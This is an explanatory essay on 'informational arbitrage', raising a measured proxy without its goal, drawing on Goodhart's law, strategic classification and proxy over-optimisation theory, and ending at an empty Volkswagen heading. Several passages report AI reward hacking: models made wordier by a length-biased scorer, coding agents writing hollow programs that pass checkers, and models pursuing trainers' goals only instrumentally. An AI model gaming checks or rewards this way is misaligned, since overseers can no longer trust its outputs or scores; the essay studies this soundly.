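# Informational arbitrage in optimisation: raising a proxy signal without achieving its goal

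## What informational arbitrage means

A company wants its staff to walk more, so it gives each employee a wristband that counts steps and pays a monthly bonus for a high count. Most employees who want the bonus walk more. One clips the band to her dog's collar, and the count rises while she sits at her desk. She is engaging in informational arbitrage, which means raising a measured quantity that stands in for a goal, without achieving the goal, because that is the easier way to earn the reward.

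Five terms help in comparing cases as different as a wristband and a computer program. The *target*, written V, is what the designer wants, here walking. The *proxy signal*, written S, is the quantity the designer measures and rewards in place of the target, here the count on the band. An *optimiser* is anything that selects actions or behaviours by how high they score, such as the employee, a firm, a training process that adjusts a computer model, or the trained model itself. *Route cost* is the effort, computation, money or risk of a penalty that the optimiser takes on to raise the signal in a particular way. A *loophole* is a feature of the task or the measure that lets the signal rise without the target. The band's loophole is that its count rises no matter whose legs are moving.

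An optimiser does not need to understand the scheme it exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a scorer for language models that rewards long answers and is poor at checking whether they are correct. Further training with this scorer can make the model wordier. A filter that keeps the best-scoring of several answers will tend to keep the wordy ones, and an automatic search for better instructions can find one that asks the model to elaborate. Each process exploits the scorer's fault without needing any representation of it.

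The arbitrage is informational because it depends on what the designer can observe. A company that could watch every employee all day would pay for walking and ignore the band. It can see only the count, so it pays for that, and the dog owner profits from the difference between the count and how much they walked.

"Informational arbitrage" is not an established technical term. "Cognitive arbitrage", by contrast, is defined in *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) as deliberately distorting what agents observe, so that their own mistaken models steer them towards an outcome that somebody else prefers. The dog owner's behaviour has been studied widely under other names. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* or specification gaming, which *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes as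 exploiting flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in a reward function, against the designer's goals. Outside AI, people speak of gaming a measure, or cite Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, the American social scientist Donald Campbell had independently noted the same problem earlier. In Campbell's version, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people corrupt the indicator and the process it monitors.

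*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, is a classic in management research. Not all of its examples are informational arbitrage. Universities hope for good teaching but pay for research, and professors who respond by focusing on research have not faked any signal, because nobody reads a publication list as a measure of teaching. An insurance company in the same article comes much closer. It wanted to pay surgical claims accurately, and it tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policy holders protested loudly when the company paid too little but often kept quiet when it paid too much, so new clerks soon learned an informal rule to pay when in doubt. Overpaying kept complaints down without improving accuracy.

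### The two routes and the test that separates them

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. In the wristband example, the graph starts with an action and ends with the step count S. On the *intended route*, the arrows run from the action to V and from V to S. The employee walks more, and the band counts the extra steps. On the *arbitrage route*, the arrows run from the action to S and bypass V. She puts the band on the dog, and the dog's movement raises the count whether or not she walks more.

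Both the walking and the dog cause a high count, in the ordinary sense of "cause", since the dog moves the counter as reliably as its owner does. The two routes differ only in whether the effect on the signal passes through the target.

The bypass can also contain more than one arrow. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a graph of this kind for language models trained on human ratings. An answer's surface features, such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, raise its score from a *reward model*, a model trained to predict the ratings. No arrow leads from the answer to what the reader prefers, so the graph shows the extreme case in which only the bypass exists. The paper calls the surface features a "spurious mediator". The word "spurious" fits the link between bullet points and quality, but bullet points do raise the score, which is why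 training reinforces them.

As the graph implies, we can test for informational arbitrage by holding V fixed and checking whether S still rises. Suppose the company turns the step count into a daily score, and an employee joins a drumming class across town. She walks there, which the company wants, and then drums for an hour, which the band wrongly counts as steps. Her score rises by 30 points. On another day a friend drives her, so she walks no more than she did before she joined, and her score still rises by 25. So 25 of the 30 points come from arbitrage and the other 5 come from the walk.

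That subtraction is safe only when the effects are linear, so that each makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. Suppose instead that drumming adds 20 points, the walk adds 5, and doing both on the same day carries her over a threshold that earns another 5. The total is still 30. Drumming adds 20 points if she gets a lift but 25 if she walks, and the walk adds 5 points without drumming but 10 with it. The separate effects, 20 and 5, add up to 5 points less than the total. Those 5 points come from the combination, and arithmetic gives no rule for assigning them to one route. Anyone who reports how much of a score is arbitrage therefore has to state the level at which V was fixed. The yes-or-no question depends less on that level, and here it has the same answer at both levels.

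In practice, V is often impossible to measure, let alone hold fixed. An investigator can instead run a *counterfactual test*, which changes or removes the loophole and checks whether the score stays high. For example, the company might replace the bands with ones that recognise the wearer's pulse. The walkers' counts would stay the same and the dog owner's would drop sharply. The swap has to be unannounced, because if the dog owner hears of it in advance, she may start walking and keep her count steady, even though the dog produced all of last month's count.

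### When an optimiser switches routes

An optimiser that counts only payment and cost compares net gains. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 to the employee whichever way she earns it. Walking far enough costs her 6 in time and sore feet, and the dog costs her 2. Her net gain is 4 by the intended route and 8 by the arbitrage route, so she uses the dog. Write P for the payment, C(int) for the cost of the intended route and C(arb) for the cost of the arbitrage route. Arbitrage is the better deal when

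P − C(arb) > P − C(int), which is the same as C(arb) < C(int).

When both routes earn the same payment, the optimiser takes the cheaper one.

She would switch to walking if the cost of the dog route rose by more than 4 relative to the cost of walking. The dog route could go from 2 to above 6, for instance if the company started spot checks and she had to reckon with a penalty, or walking could fall from 6 to below 2. A combination would also work, such as adding 3 to the dog route and taking a little over 1 off walking. If the relative change were exactly 4, she would have no reason to prefer either.

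Because walking and using the dog earn the same bonus, its size doesn't affect which one gives her the larger net gain. Doubling the bonus to 20 would give her 14 for walking and 18 for using the dog, so her choice would stay the same. Cutting it to 5 would be worse, because walking would lose her 1 while the dog would still earn her 3. Any bonus between 2 and 6 therefore attracts only arbitrageurs. A designer can do better by making the payments unequal. If the dog could produce only half the count, and half the count earned 5 instead of the full 10, she would net 4 for walking and 3 for using the dog, and she would walk.

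All this assumes an optimiser that cares only about reward and effort, but people often care about other things. Kerr grants that some employees will care about doing the job well even without a formal reward. In the example, an employee who values her enjoyment of walking at 5 has a net gain of 9 from walking, so she walks and leaves the dog at home. It is an open question whether trained AI models seek reward at all. The condition also assumes that the optimiser has found the easier route.

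Effort is only one part of route cost, so a cheaper route isn't necessarily a lazier one. An employee who spends a weekend building a motorised cradle to rock his wristband saves himself little trouble that weekend. The condition describes him correctly if the cradle saves him more trouble over the year than it took to build, but not if he built it just because he likes building things.

The condition also means that good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes *instrumental alignment*, in which a trained model has an objective different from its trainers' but raises theirs as a means to its own. The model takes the intended route because, in the training environment, raising the trainers' objective also raises its own. The definition covers only that environment. If the model had an easier way to raise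 its own objective, it would no longer have a reason to raise the trainers' objective.

Informational arbitrage resembles arbitrage in finance but differs from it in three ways. A trader buys a good where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. Similarly, the company pays 10 for a high count, which the employee can produce at a cost of 6 or 2. But the trader delivers exactly the good the buyer ordered, while a count from the dog looks the same as a count from walking and lacks the one thing the company was paying for. Trading also tends to remove the price difference, because purchases push up the low price and sales push down the high one. Using the dog does not raise the cost of a count, and the cost probably falls if colleagues share the trick, so the gap stays open until the designer notices and closes it. Finally, textbook arbitrage is free of risk, whereas the dog owner can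 always get caught.

### Which Goodhart effects belong here

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, some of which involve no bypass. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It distinguishes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

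The regressional effect requires only an inexact measure. Suppose S equals V plus random error, and the company gives a prize for the highest count. The winner is probably a keen walker whose band also overcounted her steps. If walking and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, people whose counts are 4,000 steps above the mean have walked only 2,000 above it on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is not informational arbitrage, because nobody has acted on the signal. The company has only chosen among existing counts, and the winner probably still walks more than most people.

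In the extremal effect, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been a simplification that fitted the ordinary range, as a straight line can match a curve closely over the middle values but miss it badly at the ends. The world may also change past a boundary, or the instrument may, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Again, no bypass is necessary. A person who walks forty kilometres a day on a bad knee has raised the count by walking, as intended, but the company's assumption that more walking is always better has failed.

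Causal effects arise when somebody intervenes rather than only selecting, and they include the first cases that meet the test. In metric manipulation, the simplest variant, somebody sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. The paper's example is a teacher who changes the grades, and an employee who edits the count in the wristband's app does the same. In an intermediary intervention, somebody acts on a link in the chain between goal and metric. Walking moves the band and the band's movement produces the count, so clipping the band to a dog is an intermediary intervention. In both variants the signal rises while V stays the same.

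An intervention on a shared cause is a more awkward case. A teacher might train skills that help with exams in general, so that pupils do better on two exams, one of which is used as a measure of the other. The score on the measuring exam would have risen even if the other score had not, so strictly the test for arbitrage detects a bypass, even though the target also improved. A positive result therefore shows how the signal rose, but not whether anyone lost by it.

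Adversarial effects involve a second party with goals of its own. In one version, this party gets no reward for the metric but exploits the fact that someone else will select on it. The version most relevant to informational arbitrage is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. A regulator rewards an agent according to a metric, and the agent raises the metric through some other cause that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. Breeding increases the number of dead cobras even if the number of wild ones stays the same. The paper also describes a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive by selecting harder and so causes regressional or extremal effects. This is not informational arbitrage,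 because the agent does not bypass the goal.

Informational arbitrage therefore covers metric manipulation and intermediary interventions, whether carried out by the regulator or by an agent for a reward, with shared causes as a borderline case. Later authors apply the four labels more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies one kind of misbehaviour by AI coding agents, hollow implementations, as "extremal". These are programs that satisfy the automatic checker without doing the work. On the original definitions, many of them look more like a causal or a cobra effect, since the agent gets the passing result without writing a working program. The label matters because the remedies differ. A designer facing an extremal effect can reduce the pressure and stay in the range where the measure was sound, but this will not remove a loophole that is already the easier route at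 low pressure.

### When optimising a proxy does harm

Informational arbitrage, as defined here, does not require the target to get worse. The dog owner may walk exactly as much as she did before the scheme began. Formal definitions of reward hacking usually do require some loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is *hackable* if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. The step count meets this condition because the band shows 12,000 steps when the dog wears it and the owner does no extra walking, but only 8,000 when she wears it on a decent walk. The condition describes the measure and the options available, so meeting it does not show that anyone has used the loophole.

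*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a different definition, given by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024. It starts with a reference policy, which can be thought of as behaviour before the optimisation, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy. On this definition, the dog owner is reward hacking if she gives up her evening walk because the dog now earns the bonus, but not if she keeps to her old habits.

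Whether the target falls is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on the conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between proxy and target does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, and that the Goodhart mechanisms do not imply that every proxy turns harmful. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), Neth works out conditions under which harm follows.

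His model comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). The world has several features, each with a lowest possible level, and limited resources mean that they cannot all be high at once. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. In the simplest example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the optimiser maximises x alone, y falls to 0 and x rises to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25.

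Whether moving to the corner does harm depends on the starting state. The move is a small gain from (2, 2), where the true utility is 4, but a serious loss from (3, 3), where it is 6. The proxy, the resource limit and the optimiser are the same in both cases.

Optimising the proxy can also raise true utility before lowering it. Some resources are unused at (3, 3), and an optimiser that uses those first can raise x to about 3.58 while y stays at 3, which brings true utility to about 6.58. After that, it can raise x further only by lowering y, and true utility falls towards 4.25. Someone who checked progress early would have concluded, correctly at that point, that the proxy was working well.

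Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the corner result holds beyond this example. When optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature outside the proxy is at its lowest level. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of those features, spend the freed resources on a measured feature, and raise the proxy further. They then argued that over-optimisation follows, given a technical condition called Compactness. Roughly, this means that one cannot go on forever in any direction without either running out of resources or dropping below a given level of utility. Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only where the unmeasured features have far enough to fall. In the example, the optimiser that starts from (2, 2) avoids harm because features cannot fall below zero. He also finds the condition too strong, because it rules out any utility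 function with a limit to how bad things can get.

He offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds throughout, because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where no state without beauty can reach the present utility of 6, but fails from (2, 2), where the corner has a utility above the present 4.

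None of this requires a bypass. Happiness in the example is a real part of what matters, and the damage comes from what the optimiser neglects while raising it. But the theorem also covers a proxy that shares no feature with the target. Let true utility be x alone and the proxy y alone, with both drawing on the same resources. In the wristband example, x is walking and y is whatever keeps the dog trotting, and both take up the employee's time. An employee who maximises the count ends with walking at its minimum, so anyone who walked more than that beforehand walks less under the scheme. If the dog took no time from her walks, this argument for harm would not apply, and the company would only have paid for nothing and lost its measure of walking.

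Neth acknowledges the model's limits. Its basic form does not include uncertainty. The results concern the long run and give no rate, so a designer cannot use them to predict how soon a proxy will fail. The model also leaves out strategic interaction, so it does not cover a company that replaces the wristbands or an employee who keeps the dog out of sight.

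## A student who can study or cheat

The company with the wristbands rewarded a single count, so the employee raised it in whichever way was easier for her. An evaluator who measures two things can do more to encourage the intended behaviour, even if each measure has an easy loophole. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out how much more. In their main example, a teacher wants her students to learn the material but can observe only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

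A student has a fixed budget of effort, say ten hours, and divides it among the three activities. The teacher cannot see how he divides it. She announces a rule that turns the two marks into a grade, and he then spends his hours in whatever way earns the highest grade. In symbols, if x_j is the effort he puts into activity j, and α_ji is the contribution of an hour of that activity to mark i, then the mark is

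F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j),

where f_i always increases but may flatten out, so that later hours add less than earlier ones. The grade can depend on the marks F_i but not on the hours x_j. Kleinberg and Raghavan put one restriction on the rule, which they call monotonicity. Higher marks must never lower the grade, and there must always be some mark that would raise the grade if it went up.

Under any such rule the student uses all ten hours, because more effort can always raise his grade. A student who cheats in this model therefore works exactly as long as one who studies, and gets more marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the model is equivalent to one with no limit on hours, in which each hour of work subtracts a fixed amount from the student's payoff, because for any such amount some limit on hours produces the same behaviour. So we can't tell from his cheating whether he wants to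 save effort or to get the most marks from the effort he has.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose that returns are linear. An hour of study adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. Cheating therefore raises the test mark faster than study does, and copying does the same for the homework mark. A student graded only on the test would cheat for all ten hours.

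Now let the grade be a weighted average, with weight w on the test and 1 − w on the homework. An hour of study adds 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 to the grade, whatever w is. An hour of cheating adds 3w, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying raises the grade most when 3w < 2 and 3(1 − w) < 2, that is, when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. With equal weights, an hour of study adds 2, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4, so the student cheats.

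The teacher cannot always deter both cheating and copying by balancing the two marks. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, she needs w < 0.4 to deter cheating and w > 0.6 to deter copying, and no weight meets both conditions. Any other formula that rewards higher marks would also fail, because half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying add 2.5 points to both marks, while an hour of study adds only 2 to both.

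If each loophole adds c points, study is at least as good as the alternatives when cw ≤ 2 and c(1 − w) ≤ 2. Adding the two conditions gives c ≤ 4, so the threshold between 3 and 5 is 4. At exactly 4, only equal weights work, and the student is then indifferent between studying and cheating, so the teacher has to hope that he chooses to study.

The loopholes need not be equally good. If cheating adds α points per hour, it takes 2/α hours of cheating to match an hour of study, and the same formula applies to copying. The sum of these two times is the total time it takes to fake an hour of study. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that suitable weights exist exactly when that total is at least one hour. If both loopholes add 3 points per hour, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 hours, or 80 minutes, so suitable weights exist. If both add 5, it is 48 minutes, and no weights work. If cheating adds 6 and copying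 adds 2.5, it is 68 minutes, so the teacher can still succeed, but only if the test counts for between a fifth and a third of the grade. Even if she thinks the test is the better measure of learning, she has to give it the smaller weight because it is so easy to cheat on.

The same reasoning applies to a restaurant that wants a high rank on a review site. It can pay for good reviews, or pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors. Ranking by a balance of reviews and check-ins gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food than ranking by either alone.

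### The general result

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any number of activities and marks. An evaluator can induce a given plan of effort exactly when the agent cannot switch to another plan that scores at least as well on every mark with less effort. If any monotone rule induces the plan, so does some linear rule, which adds up the marks with fixed weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give an efficient algorithm that either finds the weights or proves that none exist.

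The proof depends on a quantity called *substitutability*, written κ. For study, it is the smallest number of hours, spread over any activities, that raises every mark by at least as much as one hour of study does. It can't exceed 1, because studying for that hour is always an option. With loopholes worth 5, κ is 0.8, because 24 minutes of cheating and 24 of copying are enough. With loopholes worth 3, cheating and copying would take 80 minutes, so κ is 1 because studying is quicker.

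One half of the theorem follows quickly. If κ is below 1, a student who studies at all can replace each hour of study with less than an hour of cheating without lowering any mark, then use the time saved to raise his marks. His original plan is therefore not optimal under any monotone rule.

The other half is to show that suitable weights exist whenever κ equals 1. Finding κ is a linear programme, which means minimising a sum subject to linear limits. Its dual, a partner problem with the same optimal value, is to choose a weight for a point on each mark so that no activity earns more than 1 weighted point per hour and study earns as many as possible. If κ is 1, some choice of weights therefore gives study 1 weighted point per hour and no other activity more, and the teacher can use those weights. In the example with loopholes worth 3, a weight of 1/4 on each mark gives study 1 per hour and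 cheating 3/4. With loopholes worth 5, no weight can exceed 1/5, so study earns at most 0.8, which is the value of κ.

If later hours add less than earlier ones, the same argument works with the returns on the last hour of effort. The right weights then depend on how many hours the student has and how fast his returns diminish, but whether such weights exist depends on neither. A teacher therefore doesn't need to know exactly how long her students work to tell whether they exist.

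An evaluator may be able to encourage either of two kinds of effort but not both at once. Suppose a history teacher sets an essay and a test. An hour of reading sources adds 3 points to the essay mark, an hour of learning dates adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of memorising a bought crib sheet adds 2 to both. She can get students to read by grading only the essay, or to learn dates by grading only the test. To get some of each, she must make the two equally rewarding, which means weighting the marks equally if returns are linear. Reading and learning dates then each add 1.5 points an hour to the average mark, while memorising the crib sheet adds 2 because it raises both marks, as study did in the first classroom. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a construction with these numbers to show that finding the largest set of desirable activities that one rule can encourage together is, in general,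 computationally intractable.

### When a single pass mark decides

The classroom model belongs to *strategic classification*, the study of decision rules for people who know the rule and adapt to it. Much of the early work treated all adaptation as manipulation and looked for rules that would withstand it. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that a rule whose decisions nobody can influence also gives nobody a reason to improve. They also object to keeping the rule secret, because people can work it out by watching its decisions, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage over everyone else.

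Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes the teacher can award any grade, but many evaluators can only accept or reject, and they leave open which rules are best in that case. In the standard model of a single decision, an applicant has one score and must reach a pass mark. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), the main result of that literature is that the applicant takes whichever action reaches the pass mark with the least effort. If faking a point takes less effort than earning it honestly, no choice of pass mark can make him improve, and the evaluator needs outside help such as a subsidy. This is the wristband employee's switching condition, applied to each point. The student in the classroom avoids this problem because an hour of honest study raises both his marks, but where there is only one score, honest effort needs some other advantage.

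One possible advantage of studying is that it works better than cheating. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), manipulation is easier than improvement, but its effect is uncertain and tends to be smaller. Suppose that a student gains 1 from passing, loses 0.2 by cheating and loses 0.5 by studying. Cheating adds between 0 and 10 points and studying adds between 10 and 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. A student who is 6 points short has a 40% chance of passing if he cheats, for an expected net gain of 0.2. He is certain to pass if he studies, for a net gain of 0.5, so he studies. A student who is only 2 points short has an 80% chance of passing if he cheats, for an expected net gain of 0.6, so he cheats. With these numbers, students less than 3 points short cheat, those between 3 and 15 points short study, and those further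 away do nothing.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find three patterns of behaviour, depending on how the two actions compare in difficulty and effect. In all three, the people just below the pass mark manipulate. If improvement is hard enough, nobody chooses it, however far they are from the pass mark. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh suggest a parallel with reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grade averages, but a high average does not place a student just below a pass mark, so these reports offer little support.

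Raising the pass mark changes who cheats. If it goes up by 5, the student who was 2 points short is now 7 points short and starts to study. A student who used to pass by 3 points is now 2 points short and starts to cheat. A student who was studying because they were 12 points short is now 17 points short and gives up. The overall effect depends on how many students are at each distance from the pass mark. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under fairly restrictive assumptions about how scores are distributed, a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold than one that does not. Unqualified people then manipulate less and qualified people manipulate more. Where improvement is not too difficult, both groups also improve more. The firm raises the threshold to make better selections, so the additional improvement is a by-product.

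### Effort that lasts

Honest effort may also have the advantage of lasting. A student who learns some algebra this term still knows most of it next term, while one who copied has to copy again. Huang and colleagues model a person who faces a series of tests and keeps only part of what he has learned from one period to the next. Write c⁺ for the cost of an honest point, c⁻ for the cost of a faked one, γ for the fraction of ability he retains, and β for the value he puts now on a unit of reward next period. They prove that he never makes an honest effort, whatever the thresholds, if

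(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻.

Suppose that earning a point honestly takes 5 units of effort and faking one takes 2. In a one-off test, the student would cheat. Now suppose he retains 80% of what he learns and values next term's rewards at 90% of this term's. A point he learns today leaves him 0.8 of a point next term, which saves him 4 units of effort then, worth 3.6 to him now. The net effort of an honest point is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4, less than the 2 needed to fake it, so he studies. If he retained only half, the saving would be worth 2.25 and the net effort would be 2.75, so he would cheat. Forgetting and impatience affect his choice only through βγ, the product of the retention rate and the discount factor, which has to be at least 0.6 in this example for studying to be worthwhile.

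Getting under the limit makes honest effort possible but does not guarantee it, because the thresholds matter too. With only two levels, and leaving aside the lowest thresholds, Huang and colleagues find that people either improve or do nothing if the threshold is modest, and either cheat or do nothing if it is very high. In between, those close to the threshold improve and those further below it cheat. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found the reverse, because their model makes different assumptions about the effort required. If cheating takes a fixed amount of effort and has an uncertain effect, it is most tempting to someone who needs only a little luck. If each point takes additional effort, a student just below the threshold can close the gap honestly with little work and then only has to maintain his level, while a student far below would have to work much harder before seeing any benefit.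 He may do better to fake the points for a few terms, until the gap grows so wide that even faking them takes too much effort. Neither pattern is a safe prediction for a real exam unless one knows which kind of cheating is available.

Promotion can make people more able, for example because teachers pay more attention to pupils in the top set. Huang and colleagues call this the leg-up effect. It allows the evaluator to set higher thresholds, but if the threshold is low, a student may cheat to cover some or all of the distance to it and rely on promotion to make them more able afterwards. Huang and colleagues also construct a sequence of thresholds that, under mild conditions, leads people to arbitrarily high levels by honest effort alone.

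The steps have to be the right size. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), a related paper by the same researchers, compares a person who never games the tests with one who never improves. Thresholds that rise gradually can leave the honest person better off in the long run, even though each point is easier to fake than to earn. Under other rules, the person who games does better, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels. Someone who considers only the current test always games it if gaming is easier, so the remedy depends on people thinking ahead.

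### Why a manipulable signal deserves less weight

So far the evaluator has wanted to change what people do. Sometimes she only wants to know what they are like, and in that case gaming harms her by making the signal less informative. Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight she should give such a signal in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021).

Take a college that awards scholarships and wants the amount to match each applicant's real preparation, η. It observes a test score, x, and multiplies it by a weight, β, to set the award. Applicants coach themselves for the test, and they do more of it when more money depends on the score:

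x = η + mβγ.

Here γ is the applicant's gaming ability, which includes access to good coaching, and m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. (The letters β and γ have nothing to do with discounting and retention here.)

A naive college looks at scores from before any scholarships existed, finds that each point of score corresponds to a point of preparation, and sets the weight at 1. Applicants then turn to coaching, the scores become less informative, and a new regression gives a lower weight. The college can keep adjusting until the weight it uses best fits the data produced under that weight. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, this happens at 0.7. They prove that the college should go lower still, say to 0.6. Applicants then coach less, and the scores become informative enough that a regression on them would give a weight of about 0.75. The college has to keep the lower weight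 anyway, because raising it would increase coaching again.

At 0.7 the college is making the best possible use of the scores it has, so going slightly lower does little harm. But it also reduces coaching, which improves the scores straight away. The gain is first order and the loss is second order, so some reduction below 0.7 always helps.

Frankel and Kartik also compute a specific case, in which preparation and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally, and m is 1. If the college also adds the best fixed amount to every award, its average squared error is

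(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in preparation, and the second is the error from gaming. Weights of 0 and 1 both give an error of 1, so taking the scores at face value is no better than ignoring them. The repeated adjustments settle at 0.68, where the error is about 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of about 0.29, though a regression on the scores produced at that weight would give 0.74. Here, most of the reduction in error comes from allowing for gaming at all, and going below the regression weight adds a modest amount.

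Scores lose information because applicants differ in their ability to game them. If everyone had the same gaming ability, coaching would add the same amount to every score and the college could subtract it. The college also needs to be able to stick to its rule of making less than full use of the scores. Where many colleges compete for the same students, a college that follows this rule puts itself at a disadvantage, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the higher weight, with less accurate admissions.

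Frankel and Kartik's advice is for an evaluator who regards all the extra effort as gaming. If she values the effort itself, as a teacher values study, then lowering the weight of the test also lowers the reward for studying, and Frankel and Kartik accept that the result could reverse. The teacher in the first classroom also had to give less weight to an easily cheated test, but she did it to make studying a better use of an hour than cheating, and she could shift the weight to homework, which would have been impossible if the test were the only mark.

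### What the evaluator has to know

The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model knows how much an hour of each activity adds to each mark, and which activities count as learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that this is a lot to know. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and add to. Applicants hear of this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged improvement, but if good engineers just tend to contribute, the extra contributions don't change anyone's skill. Skill and contributions are correlated in both cases, so the company may not be able to tell from its records of past applicants which case it is in.

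They define improvement as the average change in the target caused by people's response to the rule. If that change is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. This is close to the test that holds the target fixed, but the two can give different results. The employee who walked to her drumming class got 25 of her 30 points by arbitrage, but she would still count as improving because she walked more. Since the definition uses an average, a rule can also count as encouraging improvement while a good part of the population games it.

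Miller and colleagues show that an evaluator can improve the target by rewarding something that doesn't cause it. Suppose that contributions are only a symptom of skill, but that contributing is miserable work for anyone who does not understand the code. The easiest way to contribute more may then be to take a course first, which does raise skill. Similarly, a high exam mark doesn't cause learning, and rewarding it is useful only as long as learning is an easier way to get it than cheating. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the causal graph and how much effort each route takes.

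Their main theorem makes the need for causal knowledge precise. Suppose a procedure takes data and how hard it is for people to change each variable, and either produces a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Someone who knows which variables are directly linked, but not which causes which, could use this procedure to find out. They would take any linked pair, treat one variable as the target, and specify that people can change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the other variable causes the target, and if it reports that none exists, the target causes the other variable. Using the procedure once per link gives the direction of every link. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds in a broad class of models but not in all.

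Data from passive observation generally cannot determine the direction of those arrows, so a method that reliably produces good incentives must also use other information, such as experiments or prior knowledge. Miller and colleagues stress that this does not prove good incentives are impossible or especially hard to compute. For example, a teacher already knows that studying causes learning and copying does not. The result matters more when nobody is sure what causes what. Miller and colleagues mention rewards for punctuality, which seem likely to make workers more productive, although a study of one such scheme suggested otherwise.

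Even a teacher with the right causal graph may find that no single grading weight gets every student to study. Suppose that an hour of study adds 2 to each mark for everyone. Ann gains 4.5 an hour from cheating and 2.5 from copying, so she will study if the test counts for between 20% and 44% of the grade. Ben's figures are reversed, so he will study if the test counts for between 56% and 80%. The teacher could induce either of them to study, but not both with the same weight. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers one agent or a group of identical agents, and they leave mixed groups to future work.

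The example also assumes that the student optimises perfectly. With loopholes worth 3 and a test weight of 0.65, studying earns 2 an hour and cheating earns 1.95, a difference small enough that a real student could easily misjudge it. Equal weights leave a much wider margin. Mistakes can also help the teacher, because a student who has never thought of cheating will study under almost any weights. She may then take his honesty as evidence that her grading scheme is sound, and discover the flaw only when he learns how to cheat.

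The most important assumption for informational arbitrage is that the evaluator can list the loopholes. Suppose the teacher knows about cheating on the test and copying homework, each of which adds 3 points an hour, and sensibly chooses equal weights. If somebody finds a better way to cheat on the test alone, equal weights still favour study as long as the new method adds less than 4 points an hour. But if a student gets the publisher's answer book, which covers both the test and the homework, he can add 2.5 points an hour to each. This beats study on both marks, so no weights will help, and faking an hour of study now takes 48 minutes instead of 80. The theorem still holds, but the teacher has applied it to an incomplete list of loopholes. She couldn't detect this from the two marks, because the answer book raises both, just as study does.

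## Volkswagen's emissions test

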